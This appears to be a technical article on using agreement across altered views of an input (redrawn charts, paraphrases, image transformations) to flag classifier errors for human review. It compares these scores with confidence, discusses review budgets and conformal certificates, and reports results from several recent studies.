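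The kind of change matters as well as its strength. Khanbayov and Kurban compared pairs of chart drawings that differed in each style feature with pairs that shared it. Answers differed in 45.7% of pairs drawn with different plotting libraries and 35.5% of pairs drawn with the same one, a gap of about ten percentage points. Printing values on the bars made a difference of about four points, and turning the bars sideways about two. Khanbayov and Kurban could not distinguish the effects of the other features, such as palette and font, from zero. Redrawing a chart in eight colour schemes would therefore test very little. But they concede that changing the plotting library is less purely cosmetic than changing the palette, so the change that produces the most disagreement is also the easiest to suspect of altering more than the chart's appearance.

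### Checking that the right answer survives

Views that change the right answer are a common problem with text. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using rules such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". On average 18% of the tests failed. They examined more than 900 failures by hand and found that only around 60% were real faults. If that held for all the failures, about 7% of all tests would have raised a false alarm.

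Cho and colleagues attribute most of these false alarms to limits of the method, and having a language model write the altered texts did not eliminate the false alarms. But some rules produced many failures and few false alarms, and Cho and colleagues suggest using those first.

The simplest safeguard is to show a sample of views to people who have not seen the original or its label, and ask them for the answer. The sample has to be fairly large. Kalita and Singh's screening, which used a vision-language model instead of people, covered 60 altered images for each of the six views and left out the retinal scans. None of the images changed class, but with only 60 per view, the true rate of changed labels for any one view could still be as high as 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 1%, an operator would need about 300 images per view with no changes.

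### Running the model

Before attributing a changed answer to a view, the operator should run the model twice on the same unaltered input. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which tests programs that locate people's joints in pictures, includes this as a sanity check. If the two runs differ, the operator must turn off the randomness or repeat each run enough times to average it out. With a language model, the instructions should also stay the same while the input text changes, because new instructions might themselves change the answer.

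The operator should also check that the model received the intended views. Khanbayov and Kurban's software drew about half of the charts with one plotting library and half with another. In one round of experiments, a script failed because a folder name contained a space, so the software drew every chart with the first library and recorded the substitution in a log that nobody checked. This removed the most important difference between views, and redrawing scored 0.054 lower in AUROC than resampling. After the repair, redrawing scored higher. Khanbayov and Kurban discovered the fault only when they tried to measure the effect of the plotting library and found no charts drawn with the second one.

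### Turning the answers into a score

We can use the fox photograph to compare the usual scores. The model assigned the original photograph probabilities of 0.66 for fox, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for cat. Its answer changed to "dog" on three of the eight views.

The simplest score is the share of views that keep the original answer, which Kalita and Singh call label stability. For *K* views, with original answer $\hat y$ and answer $\hat y_k$ on view *k*, it is

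$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_k=\hat y]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so *S* is 5/8 for the photograph.

This score ignores how close each view came to a flip. A second score, the confidence deviation, measures how far the top probability moves on average. If *c* is the confidence on the original and $c_k$ the top probability on view *k*, then

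$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c-c_k|$$

For the photograph, *D* is 0.085, which suggests that little has changed. *D* is this low because it compares top probabilities even when they belong to different classes. With a patch masked, the model's top prediction changed from "fox" at 0.66 to "dog" at 0.60, but the difference used in *D* is only 0.06.

Comparing the whole set of probabilities avoids this. The total variation distance adds up the changes in all the class probabilities and halves the sum:

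$$\mathrm{TV}(p,p^{(k)}) = \frac12\sum_c |p_c-p_c^{(k)}|$$

For the masked view it is 0.39, the amount of probability that left "fox" for the other two classes. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights the logarithm of each ratio of probabilities by the original probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{(k)}) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{p_c^{(k)}}$$

It is 0.34 for the masked view. Unlike total variation, it has no upper limit, so one view that gives the original answer a probability near zero can dominate the average.

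The last score, pairwise agreement, compares the views with each other instead of with the original. For the photograph it is 13/28.

| Score | Value for the fox photograph | Value if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Share keeping the original answer | 0.625 | 1 |
| Average change in top probability | 0.085 | 0 |
| Average total variation | 0.155 | 0 |
| Average Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.091 | 0 |
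| Pairwise agreement | 0.464 | 1 |

Kalita and Singh combine the first two as a weighted average, αS + (1 − α)(1 − D). With equal weights, the photograph scores 0.77. On their four image datasets, the average AUROC was 0.700 for the share of kept labels alone and 0.819 for the combination. The changes in confidence help because they separate inputs that have the same share of kept labels. Replacing *D* with total variation, or with the change in the original class's probability, gave an AUROC between 0.817 and 0.828, so the choice of formula mattered much less than including the probabilities.

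### Matching answers in words and numbers

When a model answers in free text, the check needs a rule for deciding which answers match. Suppose the operator asks which animal is in a picture, using eight wordings, and gets "fox", "A fox.", "fox", "a red fox", "red fox", "fox cub", "a small dog" and "It's a dog". If only identical strings match, the most common answer has a share of 2/8. Ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles raises it to 3/8. Grouping the answers by meaning gives six foxes and two dogs, a share of 6/8.

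Whether two answers count as the same depends on the question. "Fox" and "red fox" are the same answer to "Is it a fox or a dog?" but not to "Which species is it?" A strict test, in which each answer must imply the other, separates them because not every fox is a red fox, which is a mistake for the first question. A loose test based on similar wording can make the opposite mistake and group "the scan shows a tumour" with "the scan shows no tumour" because they share nearly every word. Either mistake distorts the score, so the operator should read a sample of the matches before trusting the score.

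Another problem is that pairwise comparisons of numbers can contradict each other. With a tolerance of 5%, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 does not match 108. Khanbayov and Kurban avoid this by counting the readings within 5% of the median, here 104, so all three agree. When they widened the tolerance from 1% to 10%, the AUROC of agreement fell by 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the model.

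### Why a few views exaggerate agreement

With few views, luck inflates the share of the most common answer, and an extreme case shows by how much. Suppose a model answers "fox" on half of all possible views and "dog" on the other half, so that the true share of either answer is 0.5. Two randomly chosen views agree half of the time, and the most common answer then has a share of 1. The other half of the time they differ, and its share is 0.5. The expected share is

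$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0.5=0.75$$

More views shrink the excess slowly.

| Number of views | Expected share of the most common answer | Expected pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Pairwise agreement has no such excess because it does not depend on which answer comes out on top. If *P*(*a*) is the chance of answer *a* on a random view, two random views match with probability

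$$A=\sum_a P(a)^2$$

The chance *A* that two views match is the collision probability, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the undecided model. Every pair of views has this same chance of matching, so the average over all pairs has an expected value of *A*, however many views there are. The pairs overlap, since each view belongs to several of them, but this affects only how much the average varies. The argument assumes the operator draws the views at random. If the operator instead uses a fixed set of six hand-picked alterations, the measured agreement applies only to those six.

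The share of views that keep the original answer is also free of this bias, because the operator takes the answer to count from the original run before looking at any view.

The bias hardly matters when the operator ranks inputs that all have eight views. On Khanbayov and Kurban's charts, pairwise agreement was on average 0.09 to 0.11 lower than the share of the most common answer, but the two scores ranked right and wrong answers about equally well. With only two possible answers, they always produce the same ranking. The bias matters if the operator compares inputs with different numbers of views, or keeps an old threshold after cutting the number of views from eight to four. After that cut, the undecided model would seem more consistent because its score would rise from 0.64 to 0.69, even though its behaviour had not changed.

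### Averaging the views instead

The same runs can also be used for test-time augmentation, which averages the model's predictions over the views to get a better answer, whereas a consistency check measures how much they differ. For the fox photograph, averaging the probabilities over the original and its eight views gives 0.53 for fox, 0.36 for dog and 0.11 for cat. The answer is still "fox", but with lower confidence than the 0.66 from the original photograph alone.

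The average doesn't show how much the views disagree. A model that gave exactly 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11 on every view would have the same average. View agreement doesn't measure confidence, so a model that answers "fox" on every view scores 1 whether its confidence is 0.51 or 0.99.

Combining the answers from several views can improve accuracy even without an alarm. For Khanbayov and Kurban's models, taking the most common answer over eight drawings (or the median, for numbers) raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points over a single drawing. But methods designed to combine answers well often discard the disagreement that an alarm needs. In *Awareness of uncertainty in classification using a multivariate model and multi-views*, Kornaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) ran an image network on 50 random crops of each photograph. One of their voting rules counts only the views whose confidence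 exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, only three views of the fox photograph would count, all labelled "fox", so the vote would be unanimous even though three of the eight views had changed the answer.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes a method that drops the view whose internal features agree least with the others, to defend a model that keeps learning during use against deliberately corrupted images. An operator who wants both a combined answer and an alarm should calculate the disagreement before dropping or reweighting any view.

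### Setting the alarm from review capacity

Reusing another model's threshold is unreliable because typical scores differ between models. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh's combined score averaged 0.911 to 0.936 for convolutional networks and 0.945 to 0.961 for vision transformers, two designs of image classifier. In another test, a barely trained network scored 0.945 because its confidence was so low everywhere that it could hardly change.

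An operator without labels can instead start from the number of answers people can check. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive each day, the model runs on eight views of each, and reviewers can check 500 answers. The table below, with invented numbers, sorts one day's inputs by how many views kept the original answer.

| Views keeping the answer | Inputs | Running total from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,300 | 10,000 |
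| 7 | 700 | 1,700 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 230 | 600 |
| 4 | 150 | 370 |
| 3 | 100 | 220 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

The reviewers can take all 370 inputs with four or fewer kept answers. That leaves 130 places for the 230 inputs tied at exactly five. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, fill the last places at random when scores are tied. Confidence is a better tie-breaker if it carries any information about errors, and it needs no extra computation because the model has already calculated it. The operator sorts the 230 inputs by confidence and takes the 130 lowest. If the last of these has a confidence of 0.58, the fox photograph, with five kept answers and a confidence of 0.66, goes out without review.

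*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which covers reviewing automatic judgements of model answers, uses the same kind of ordering. It sorts by a two-valued score first, then by the margin within each group. If the operator sorted by confidence first, agreement would almost never affect the order, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same confidence.

Confidence affects much more of the selection when the model is very stable. If the model gave the same answer on every view for 9,700 of the 10,000 inputs, ranking by agreement could fill at most 300 of the 500 places. The other 200 would have to be chosen by confidence from 9,700 inputs with identical agreement.

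The operator can also divide the reviews between the two scores. *PairAudit* (2026), a method for choosing which of a classifier's labels people should check, starts with the least confident ones and replaces a fixed share of them with labels chosen using another score. Here, the operator might keep 400 reviews for the inputs with the lowest confidence and use 100 for inputs with low agreement that confidence would have missed. The total number of reviews stays the same, so the operator can judge the change by the number of errors corrected.

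This approach uses only the order of the scores, so, as Gulati and Wunder point out, the scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. If inputs arrive one at a time, the operator cannot sort the whole day first and has to apply the cut-off from a recent day, so the number of alarms will vary. A jump from 500 to 900 alarms would overload the reviewers, but it would also be a sign that the inputs, the model or the software producing the views had changed.

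### What the unreviewed answers contain

Review capacity determines how many answers people check but not how many errors remain. The operator would fill the same 500 places whether the model was wrong on 1% of inputs or 30%. Gulati and Wunder give an exact relation between the two. If the overall error rate is *e*, the reviewers check a share *b* of the answers, and those contain a share *R* of all the errors, then the error rate among the unchecked answers is

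$$e\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Suppose 800 of the day's 10,000 answers are wrong and the 500 reviewed answers include 200 of them. Then the error rate *e* is 8%, the share reviewed *b* is 5%, and the share of errors caught *R* is 25%. The error rate among the unreviewed answers is 6.3%, or 600 errors in 9,500 answers. If the 500 inputs were chosen at random, it would stay at about 8%. Even a perfect score could send only 500 of the 800 errors to review.

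AUROC can mislead at such a small review budget. Gulati and Wunder show that, for a given error rate, it depends on the average share of errors caught across all possible budgets, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. In one of their experiments, on a language model's answers to school mathematics problems, the AUROCs of two scores did not clearly differ, but one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget. An operator who can review 5% of answers should therefore compare scores at that budget.

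### What a few hundred labels add

None of the quantities in the formula except *b* is known without labels. A few hundred labels on randomly chosen inputs let the operator estimate them and set a threshold by its error rate as well as by capacity. Labels from the reviewers' ordinary work are not enough, because they cover only the flagged answers. (Finding errors among the answers that raise no alarm needs checks of its own.)

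Labels also show how often outputs at a given level of agreement are correct. Khanbayov and Kurban divided their scores into ten bands and calculated the accuracy in each. The models were right on 86% to 92% of questions in the highest band, 80% to 86% in the next, and 55% to 68% in the third. An operator with these figures might accept only answers in the top band, knowing that about one in ten of them would be wrong.

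*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple threshold search as a baseline. The operator starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the error rate among the accepted labelled answers exceeds a target, then keeps the last threshold that met the target. That threshold may have met the target only through luck in the sample. Suppose the target is 3% and a threshold accepts 300 labelled answers, six of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9% (at 95% confidence).

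*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty. Experts label a small random subset, and the method uses their labels to calculate an upper bound on the error. It then sets the threshold using that bound instead of the observed error rate. In the example, the operator would have to choose a stricter threshold or collect more labels. The guarantee covers the collection the subset came from, and a new camera or a new kind of patient can invalidate it.

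A threshold also needs to be tested on labels that were not used to choose it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets both the error target and the review capacity, the system is not fit to run on its own under that policy. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they did not test a threshold on held-out data, so their results show how well agreement ranks answers but not how well a fixed alarm would work.

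A few hundred labels are too few for finer comparisons. With 300 labelled inputs and a model error rate of 10%, the sample contains about 30 wrong answers, too few to reliably distinguish two scores whose AUROC differs by 0.02 or 0.03.

### After an alarm

Bahat and Shakhnarovich suggest passing doubtful answers to a more reliable but more expensive mechanism, possibly a person. The calculations above, like *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), assume that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If reviewers miss one in five of the 200 errors they see, they correct 160, and 640 of the day's 800 errors remain. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes measuring how often reviewers accept wrong answers and how often they change right ones, but reports no such measurements. It also suggests counting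 review capacity in hours when some inputs take much longer than others.

Another option is to use more computing time on the flagged inputs. Gulati and Wunder had a model solve the lowest-scoring tenth of mathematics problems several more times and took the majority answer. This helps only when it corrects a wrong answer, and it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even randomly chosen problems may benefit from extra attempts, so a score is useful here only if it works better than random selection with the same amount of computing. A score that Gulati and Wunder trained on the model's internal activity did so in both of their experiments. Extra attempts would not correct an error that the model repeats every time, however reliably the score flagged it.

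### What the check costs

Running the model on *N* inputs and *K* views of each takes *N*(*K* + 1) forward passes (runs of the model). For 10,000 inputs a day and eight views, that is 90,000 passes instead of 10,000, or 160 extra passes for each of the 500 reviews. The time can grow faster than the number of passes. Kalita and Singh needed seven passes per image but measured slowdowns of 7.9 to 15.2 times on a laptop graphics card. The slowdown was greatest for MobileNetV2, a small network, probably because preparing the views takes a larger share of the time when the network is fast. With text, a language model may also have to write the paraphrases, which adds more runs.

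Using fewer views requires fewer model runs but weakens the ranking. On Khanbayov and Kurban's charts, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.70 and 0.75 with two drawings, between 0.78 and 0.85 with four, and between 0.82 and 0.91 with eight. Increasing from two drawings to four therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement seen with eight, using half as many runs as eight. An operator can also run fewer passes by skipping the views for inputs with a large margin, since their predictions rarely flip. Kalita and Singh derive a certificate for this that needs no labels and only one pass per new image.

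## Does it find the errors of image classifiers better than confidence does?

A model's first run already gives its confidence and margin, so the extra runs for view agreement are worthwhile only if they reveal errors that confidence and margin don't. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* observed in 2019 that wrong answers tend to vary more between views than right ones. But wrong answers also tend to have lower confidence, so we need to compare view agreement and confidence on the same answers.

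### The early results

In 2018, Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared the two methods on a classifier that was right on about 70% of the photographs in STL-10, a dataset with ten classes. They measured disagreement as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for a photograph and for one altered version of it. Disagreement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.809 when the altered version was a mirror image, and 0.708 to 0.798 with the other four alterations. Confidence scored 0.807, so disagreement with a single altered version was at best about as good.

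They got a larger gain from a second network, which they trained on labelled photographs to predict whether the classifier was wrong, using the logits of the original and its five altered versions. It reached 0.846, while a network trained the same way on the original's logits alone reached 0.813, so the altered versions helped. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.803 on the same classifier. However, an operator would need labelled errors to train such a detector.

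In 2020, Bahat and Shakhnarovich replaced the trained detector with an average. They took the class predicted for the original image and averaged its probability over the original and its views. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this raised the AUROC of a ResNeXt network from 0.862 to 0.873. The gain was much larger on photographs of house numbers, where 56% of the answers could be kept at a 1% error rate, instead of 17%. On ImageNet, the increase at the same error rate was only 1.7 percentage points. This method also needed some labels, because Bahat and Shakhnarovich chose the views for each dataset using a labelled sample.

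Neither paper shows that disagreement by itself finds errors better than confidence does. The 2018 paper's improvement required a trained detector, and the 2020 paper's came from a more stable estimate of confidence.

### 201 comparisons with confidence

In their October 2026 preprint, Kalita and Singh compared disagreement with confidence more widely. They evaluated 67 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds each, for a total of 201 evaluations of 1,000 images. Most of the models were frozen networks, which keep the internal features they learned from ImageNet while a new final layer learns the task. Another 14 were networks that other people had trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10.

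The consistency score here is the equal-weight combination that gave the fox photograph 0.77, and the views are the same six mild alterations. All figures below are AUROC on clean (uncorrupted) images.

| Models | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
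| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen designs on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 0.854 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence found errors better than the consistency score did in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks the gap was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score beat confidence in 6 of the 36 runs with transformers and 3 of the 42 with fully trained networks, but in none of the runs with the thirteen designs or the ensembles. It also takes 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh tried other weightings and other measures of the change in probability on the frozen convolutional networks, but none came within 0.04 of confidence.

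A weaker score can still be useful if it catches errors that the stronger score misses. Kalita and Singh tested this by fitting a model that predicts correctness from confidence and margin, then adding the view scores. Adding the share of kept answers changed the AUROC by 0.001. When they also added the movement of the top probability, the AUROC was 0.001 lower than with confidence and margin alone.

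Another test covered only answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 per run, with 15 errors among them. An operator who reviews the least confident answers first would miss these errors, so a second signal would be most valuable here. The share of kept answers scored 0.508, close to guessing, while the consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773.

Averaging was again the exception. On the fully trained networks, average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original. This contradicted Kalita and Singh's prediction, made before the experiment, that no score of this type would beat confidence on clean images. On the thirteen frozen designs, averaging tied with confidence at 0.865, while label agreement under the same kind of augmentation scored 0.742.

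The formulas suggest one reason averaging does better. The consistency score uses the absolute change in the top probability, so if a view raises the probability of "fox" from 0.66 to 0.76, this counts against the answer as much as a fall to 0.56. Averaging counts the rise for "fox" and the fall against it.

### Why an answer with a large margin rarely flips

Kalita and Singh explain their negative result with an inequality that links flips to the margin. Let *z* be the logits for the original image, γ the margin, and Δ the logit displacement, which is the list of changes that a view causes in the logits. Suppose a view flips the answer from "fox" to "dog". Before the change, the dog logit was at least γ below the fox logit:

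$$\gamma \le z_{\text{fox}} - z_{\text{dog}}$$

After the change, the dog logit is at least as high as the fox logit, so $z_{\text{dog}}+\Delta_{\text{dog}} \ge z_{\text{fox}}+\Delta_{\text{fox}}$. Rearranging this and combining it with the first line gives

$$\gamma \le \Delta_{\text{dog}} - \Delta_{\text{fox}} \le |\Delta_{\text{dog}}| + |\Delta_{\text{fox}}|$$

For any two numbers, (*a* + *b*)² is at most 2(*a*² + *b*²), because the difference between the two is (*a* − *b*)², which is never negative. The length of the displacement, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it is at least as large as the square root of the two squares for fox and dog. Therefore

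$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The same steps work for any two classes and any classifier that produces logits. In the fox photograph, where the margin was 1.0, faint noise changed the three logits by −0.6, +0.6 and +0.1, a displacement of length 0.85. Multiplying this by √2 gives 1.21, which exceeds the margin, so a flip was possible, and one occurred. Raising the brightness gave a displacement of length 0.14. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.20, which is less than the margin, so that change could not have flipped the answer.

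The inequality means that the answer can flip only if the margin is small relative to the displacement, but such a margin does not guarantee a flip. For example, adding 5 to all three logits gives a displacement of length 8.7 but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the answer, unchanged.

### When the views can add information

Whether a view flips an answer depends on the original logits and how the view changes them. The operator already has the original logits, so the views can add information about correctness only through those changes.

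Suppose 100 photographs all have the same logits, and the model is right on 80 of them. If the views flip 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 24 right and 6 wrong answers flip. The model is right on 80% of the flipped answers, the same share as before, so the flips don't help the operator find the errors. Across a whole collection, agreement would still rank answers better than guessing, because photographs with small margins flip more often and are also wrong more often, but the margin already contains that information.

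Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Let *Z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *S* the share of kept answers and *D* the average change in top probability. If the displacements are independent of *Z* once we know the logits *z*, then

$$P(Z=1 \mid z, S, D) = P(Z=1 \mid z)$$

This follows because *S* and *D* are calculated only from the logits and the displacements. The best possible ranking orders answers by their probability of being right. The views do not change that probability, so no score that uses *S* and *D* can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits.

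To test the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images from 84 runs of frozen networks into ten groups by margin. Within each group that had at least five right and five wrong answers, they checked whether wrong answers had longer displacements. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs, so wrong answers had barely longer displacements than right ones at a given margin. The share of kept answers reached an AUROC of 0.535 within the groups.

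This is good evidence about the length of the displacement, but the condition also covers its direction. The success of averaging shows that the distinction may matter. If the condition held for mirrored and shifted copies, averaging over them could not beat the best score computed from the original logits. Averaging did beat confidence, so either confidence is not that best score or these displacements carried information about correctness. We cannot tell which, because that result came from fully trained networks and the test at fixed margin covered only frozen ones.

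### A certificate against flips

The inequality also gives an operator a way to skip the views for some images. If the margin is larger than √2 times the longest displacement that any view causes, no view can flip the answer. For the fox photograph, masking a patch caused the longest displacement, and √2 times its length is 1.85:

$$R = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \lVert\Delta_k\rVert$$

Calculating *R* requires running all the views, which is the computation the operator wants to avoid. Kalita and Singh therefore use a statistical method, split-conformal prediction, to estimate how large *R* usually is from other images. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance that an image passes the test and then flips. The operator runs all the views on 1,000 unlabelled images, calculates *R* for each and takes the 951st smallest value as a threshold. The operator then certifies a new image if its margin exceeds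 the threshold, without running the views on it.

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its *R* is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The chance that its *R* exceeds the threshold is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. A certified image can flip only if its *R* is at least as large as its margin, and its margin is above the threshold. So the chance that a new image is certified and flips is also below 5%. No step uses a label, and the same method works for any number *n* of unlabelled images and any accepted chance β. The threshold is the value whose position is (*n* + 1)(1 − β), rounded up to a whole number.

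Kalita and Singh tried three values of β on the 84 runs.

| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its limit. But the limit is a share of all images, so staying under it means little when few images receive certificates. At a β of 5%, only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images received one when the models were convolutional networks, so the limit would have held even if all of those images had flipped. For transformers on STL-10, 63.5% of images received one.

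At the average certification rate of 23.2%, an operator with 10,000 images and six views would need about 56,000 runs instead of 70,000, plus a one-time 7,000 to set the threshold. The saving depends on the new images resembling those used to set the threshold. When Kalita and Singh applied a threshold set on clean images to corrupted ones, at most 0.8% received a certificate. None of these flipped, but the guarantee no longer applied.

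The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. A model that swapped the names "fox" and "dog" would receive the same certificates. The accuracy in the table is 98.9% because these models are usually right when their margin is large. The other 1.1% were wrong answers with large margins, and nearly all of these errors would be stable under the six views.

### Noise and inflated confidence

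The redundancy condition can fail if something in the image has distorted the logits. Kalita and Singh tested this with CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images altered by 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths. Across all corruptions, the consistency score was still slightly worse than confidence for the 14 fully trained networks (0.828 against 0.835). It beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images.

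The networks were most overconfident on noisy images, where their average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, the more confidence exceeded accuracy, the more the view scores added to confidence as a way to find errors (rank correlation 0.88).

The blur view explains much of the advantage. Suppose the network gives two noisy photographs the same logits and labels both "fox", but one shows a fox and the other shows a dog with specks that the network responds to as it would to fox fur. A light blur removes some of the specks. The answer for the fox photograph is likely to stay the same, while the answer for the dog photograph may change to "dog". Right and wrong answers with the same logits then respond differently to the blur, which the redundancy condition rules out. A score based on the blur view alone reached an AUROC of 0.878 on the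 noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

The gain did not carry over easily to other corruptions. Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of confidence and view scores on labelled images of one kind and tested it on images of another kind. The last column shows how much the view scores changed the AUROC.

| Labelled images used for fitting | Tested on | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | Noise | +0.13 |
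| All other corruptions, including other noise | Noise | +0.067 |
| All corruption families except noise | Noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | Noise | +0.009 |
| All corruption families except blur | Blur | −0.046 |
| All corruption families except digital corruptions | Digital corruptions | −0.012 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that view scores help only under a shift that somebody has already observed and labelled. That seems slightly too strict, because the plain consistency score beat the margin on noise without any fitting. An operator who knows that a camera produces noisy images could use the consistency score without labels. But the operator has to recognise the noise first, because replacing the margin with the consistency score would make the ranking worse on blurred images.

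Confidence is also suspect when an image belongs to none of the model's classes. Kalita and Singh showed their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers and tried to separate them from ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.890 and the consistency score 0.841. With images from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training data, the figures were 0.853 and 0.844. A version that used only the noise view did better on the house numbers, at 0.910, but nobody had predicted this and it did not beat confidence on CIFAR-100. (Deliberate attacks also inflate confidence, and there the consistency score had a clear advantage.)

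These results come from one preprint. Most of its images are small, its views are mild, and many of its networks share features learned on ImageNet. The comparison could turn out differently for large classifiers on detailed photographs, or with partial views such as crops.

### Choosing which view to trust

CLIP is a vision-language model that classifies an image by matching it to written class names. In one line of work on CLIP, the views are usually crops. The methods make 64 random crops of an image, some mirrored. They keep the crops with the lowest entropy, meaning those where the model puts most of its probability on few classes, and average the predictions. An operator might similarly handle a disagreement between views by trusting the most confident one.

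In the workshop paper *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) tested whether confidence identifies the views that give the right answer. Over all images, entropy ranked right views above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.788 for one version of CLIP and 0.738 for another. On images where the averaged answer was wrong but at least one view was right, which made up 49% to 73% of all errors, the AUROC fell to 0.503 and 0.501, about the level of chance.

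The selection of images could have caused this result by itself. Confident views tend to agree, so choosing images with a wrong average may mean choosing images with wrong confident views. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore split each image's views at random, used one half to decide whether the image belonged in the group, and measured the AUROC figures above on the other half.

On these difficult images, keeping the low-entropy views gave the right answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for randomly chosen views and 84.0% for views chosen using the correct label. Following the consensus did not help either, as views whose internal features were most typical of the image's views were slightly less likely to be right than the others (AUROC 0.454).

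The audit is about which view of an image to believe, whereas Kalita and Singh studied which images to send for review, so it does not test their result directly. It does show that ranking images by confidence can work well for finding errors even when using confidence to choose between views does not correct them. Accuracy improved slightly, on 14 of 15 datasets, when Sukumar and Thayasiyam combined entropy with the share of the image that each crop covered, which is information from outside the model's output.

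### Estimating the accuracy of a whole batch

Sometimes an operator needs to know only a model's overall accuracy on a new batch of images, not which answers are wrong. A score that ranks individual answers poorly could still help estimate that accuracy, because errors in the scores may cancel out when averaged.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled images, using labelled images from the old source to set a threshold. If the model is right on 86% of the labelled images, the operator finds the confidence level that 86% of them exceed. If 70% of a new unlabelled batch exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Kalita and Singh tried this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average. The average error was 12.4 points when they used the consistency score instead of confidence, and 9.1 points when the average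 confidence was itself taken as the accuracy.

They also tuned an alarm for corrupted data on some types of corruption and tested it on others. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on clean and corrupted data) was 94% when it used confidence and 72% when it used the consistency score.

Earlier work had shown that changes in confidence can reveal a loss of accuracy. *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, 2021) compared a classifier's average confidence on familiar and new data. Estimates of accuracy based on the difference cut the prediction error by 46% on natural distribution shifts.

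A study of 150 ImageNet classifiers gives a more favourable result for views. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, measured what they call effective invariance. If the model gives the same answer to an image and a view, with confidences *c* and *c*′, the score is

$$\mathrm{EI} = \sqrt{c\,c'}$$

If the answers differ, the score is zero. For the fox photograph, the score is 0.67 with the brighter view and zero with the noisy one. Deng and colleagues rotated the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averaged the score over each test set. Models with higher scores were more accurate. The correlation between score and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four datasets where the researchers compared effective invariance with another measure.

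The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two sets of probabilities without giving separate weight to confidence. Its correlation with accuracy was strong on one of the four datasets, at −0.86, but only between −0.30 and 0.13 on the other three. This suggests that much of the success of effective invariance comes from the confidence built into it. Deng and colleagues also found that one model's score rises and falls with its accuracy across test sets, as an operator would need to monitor a single model.

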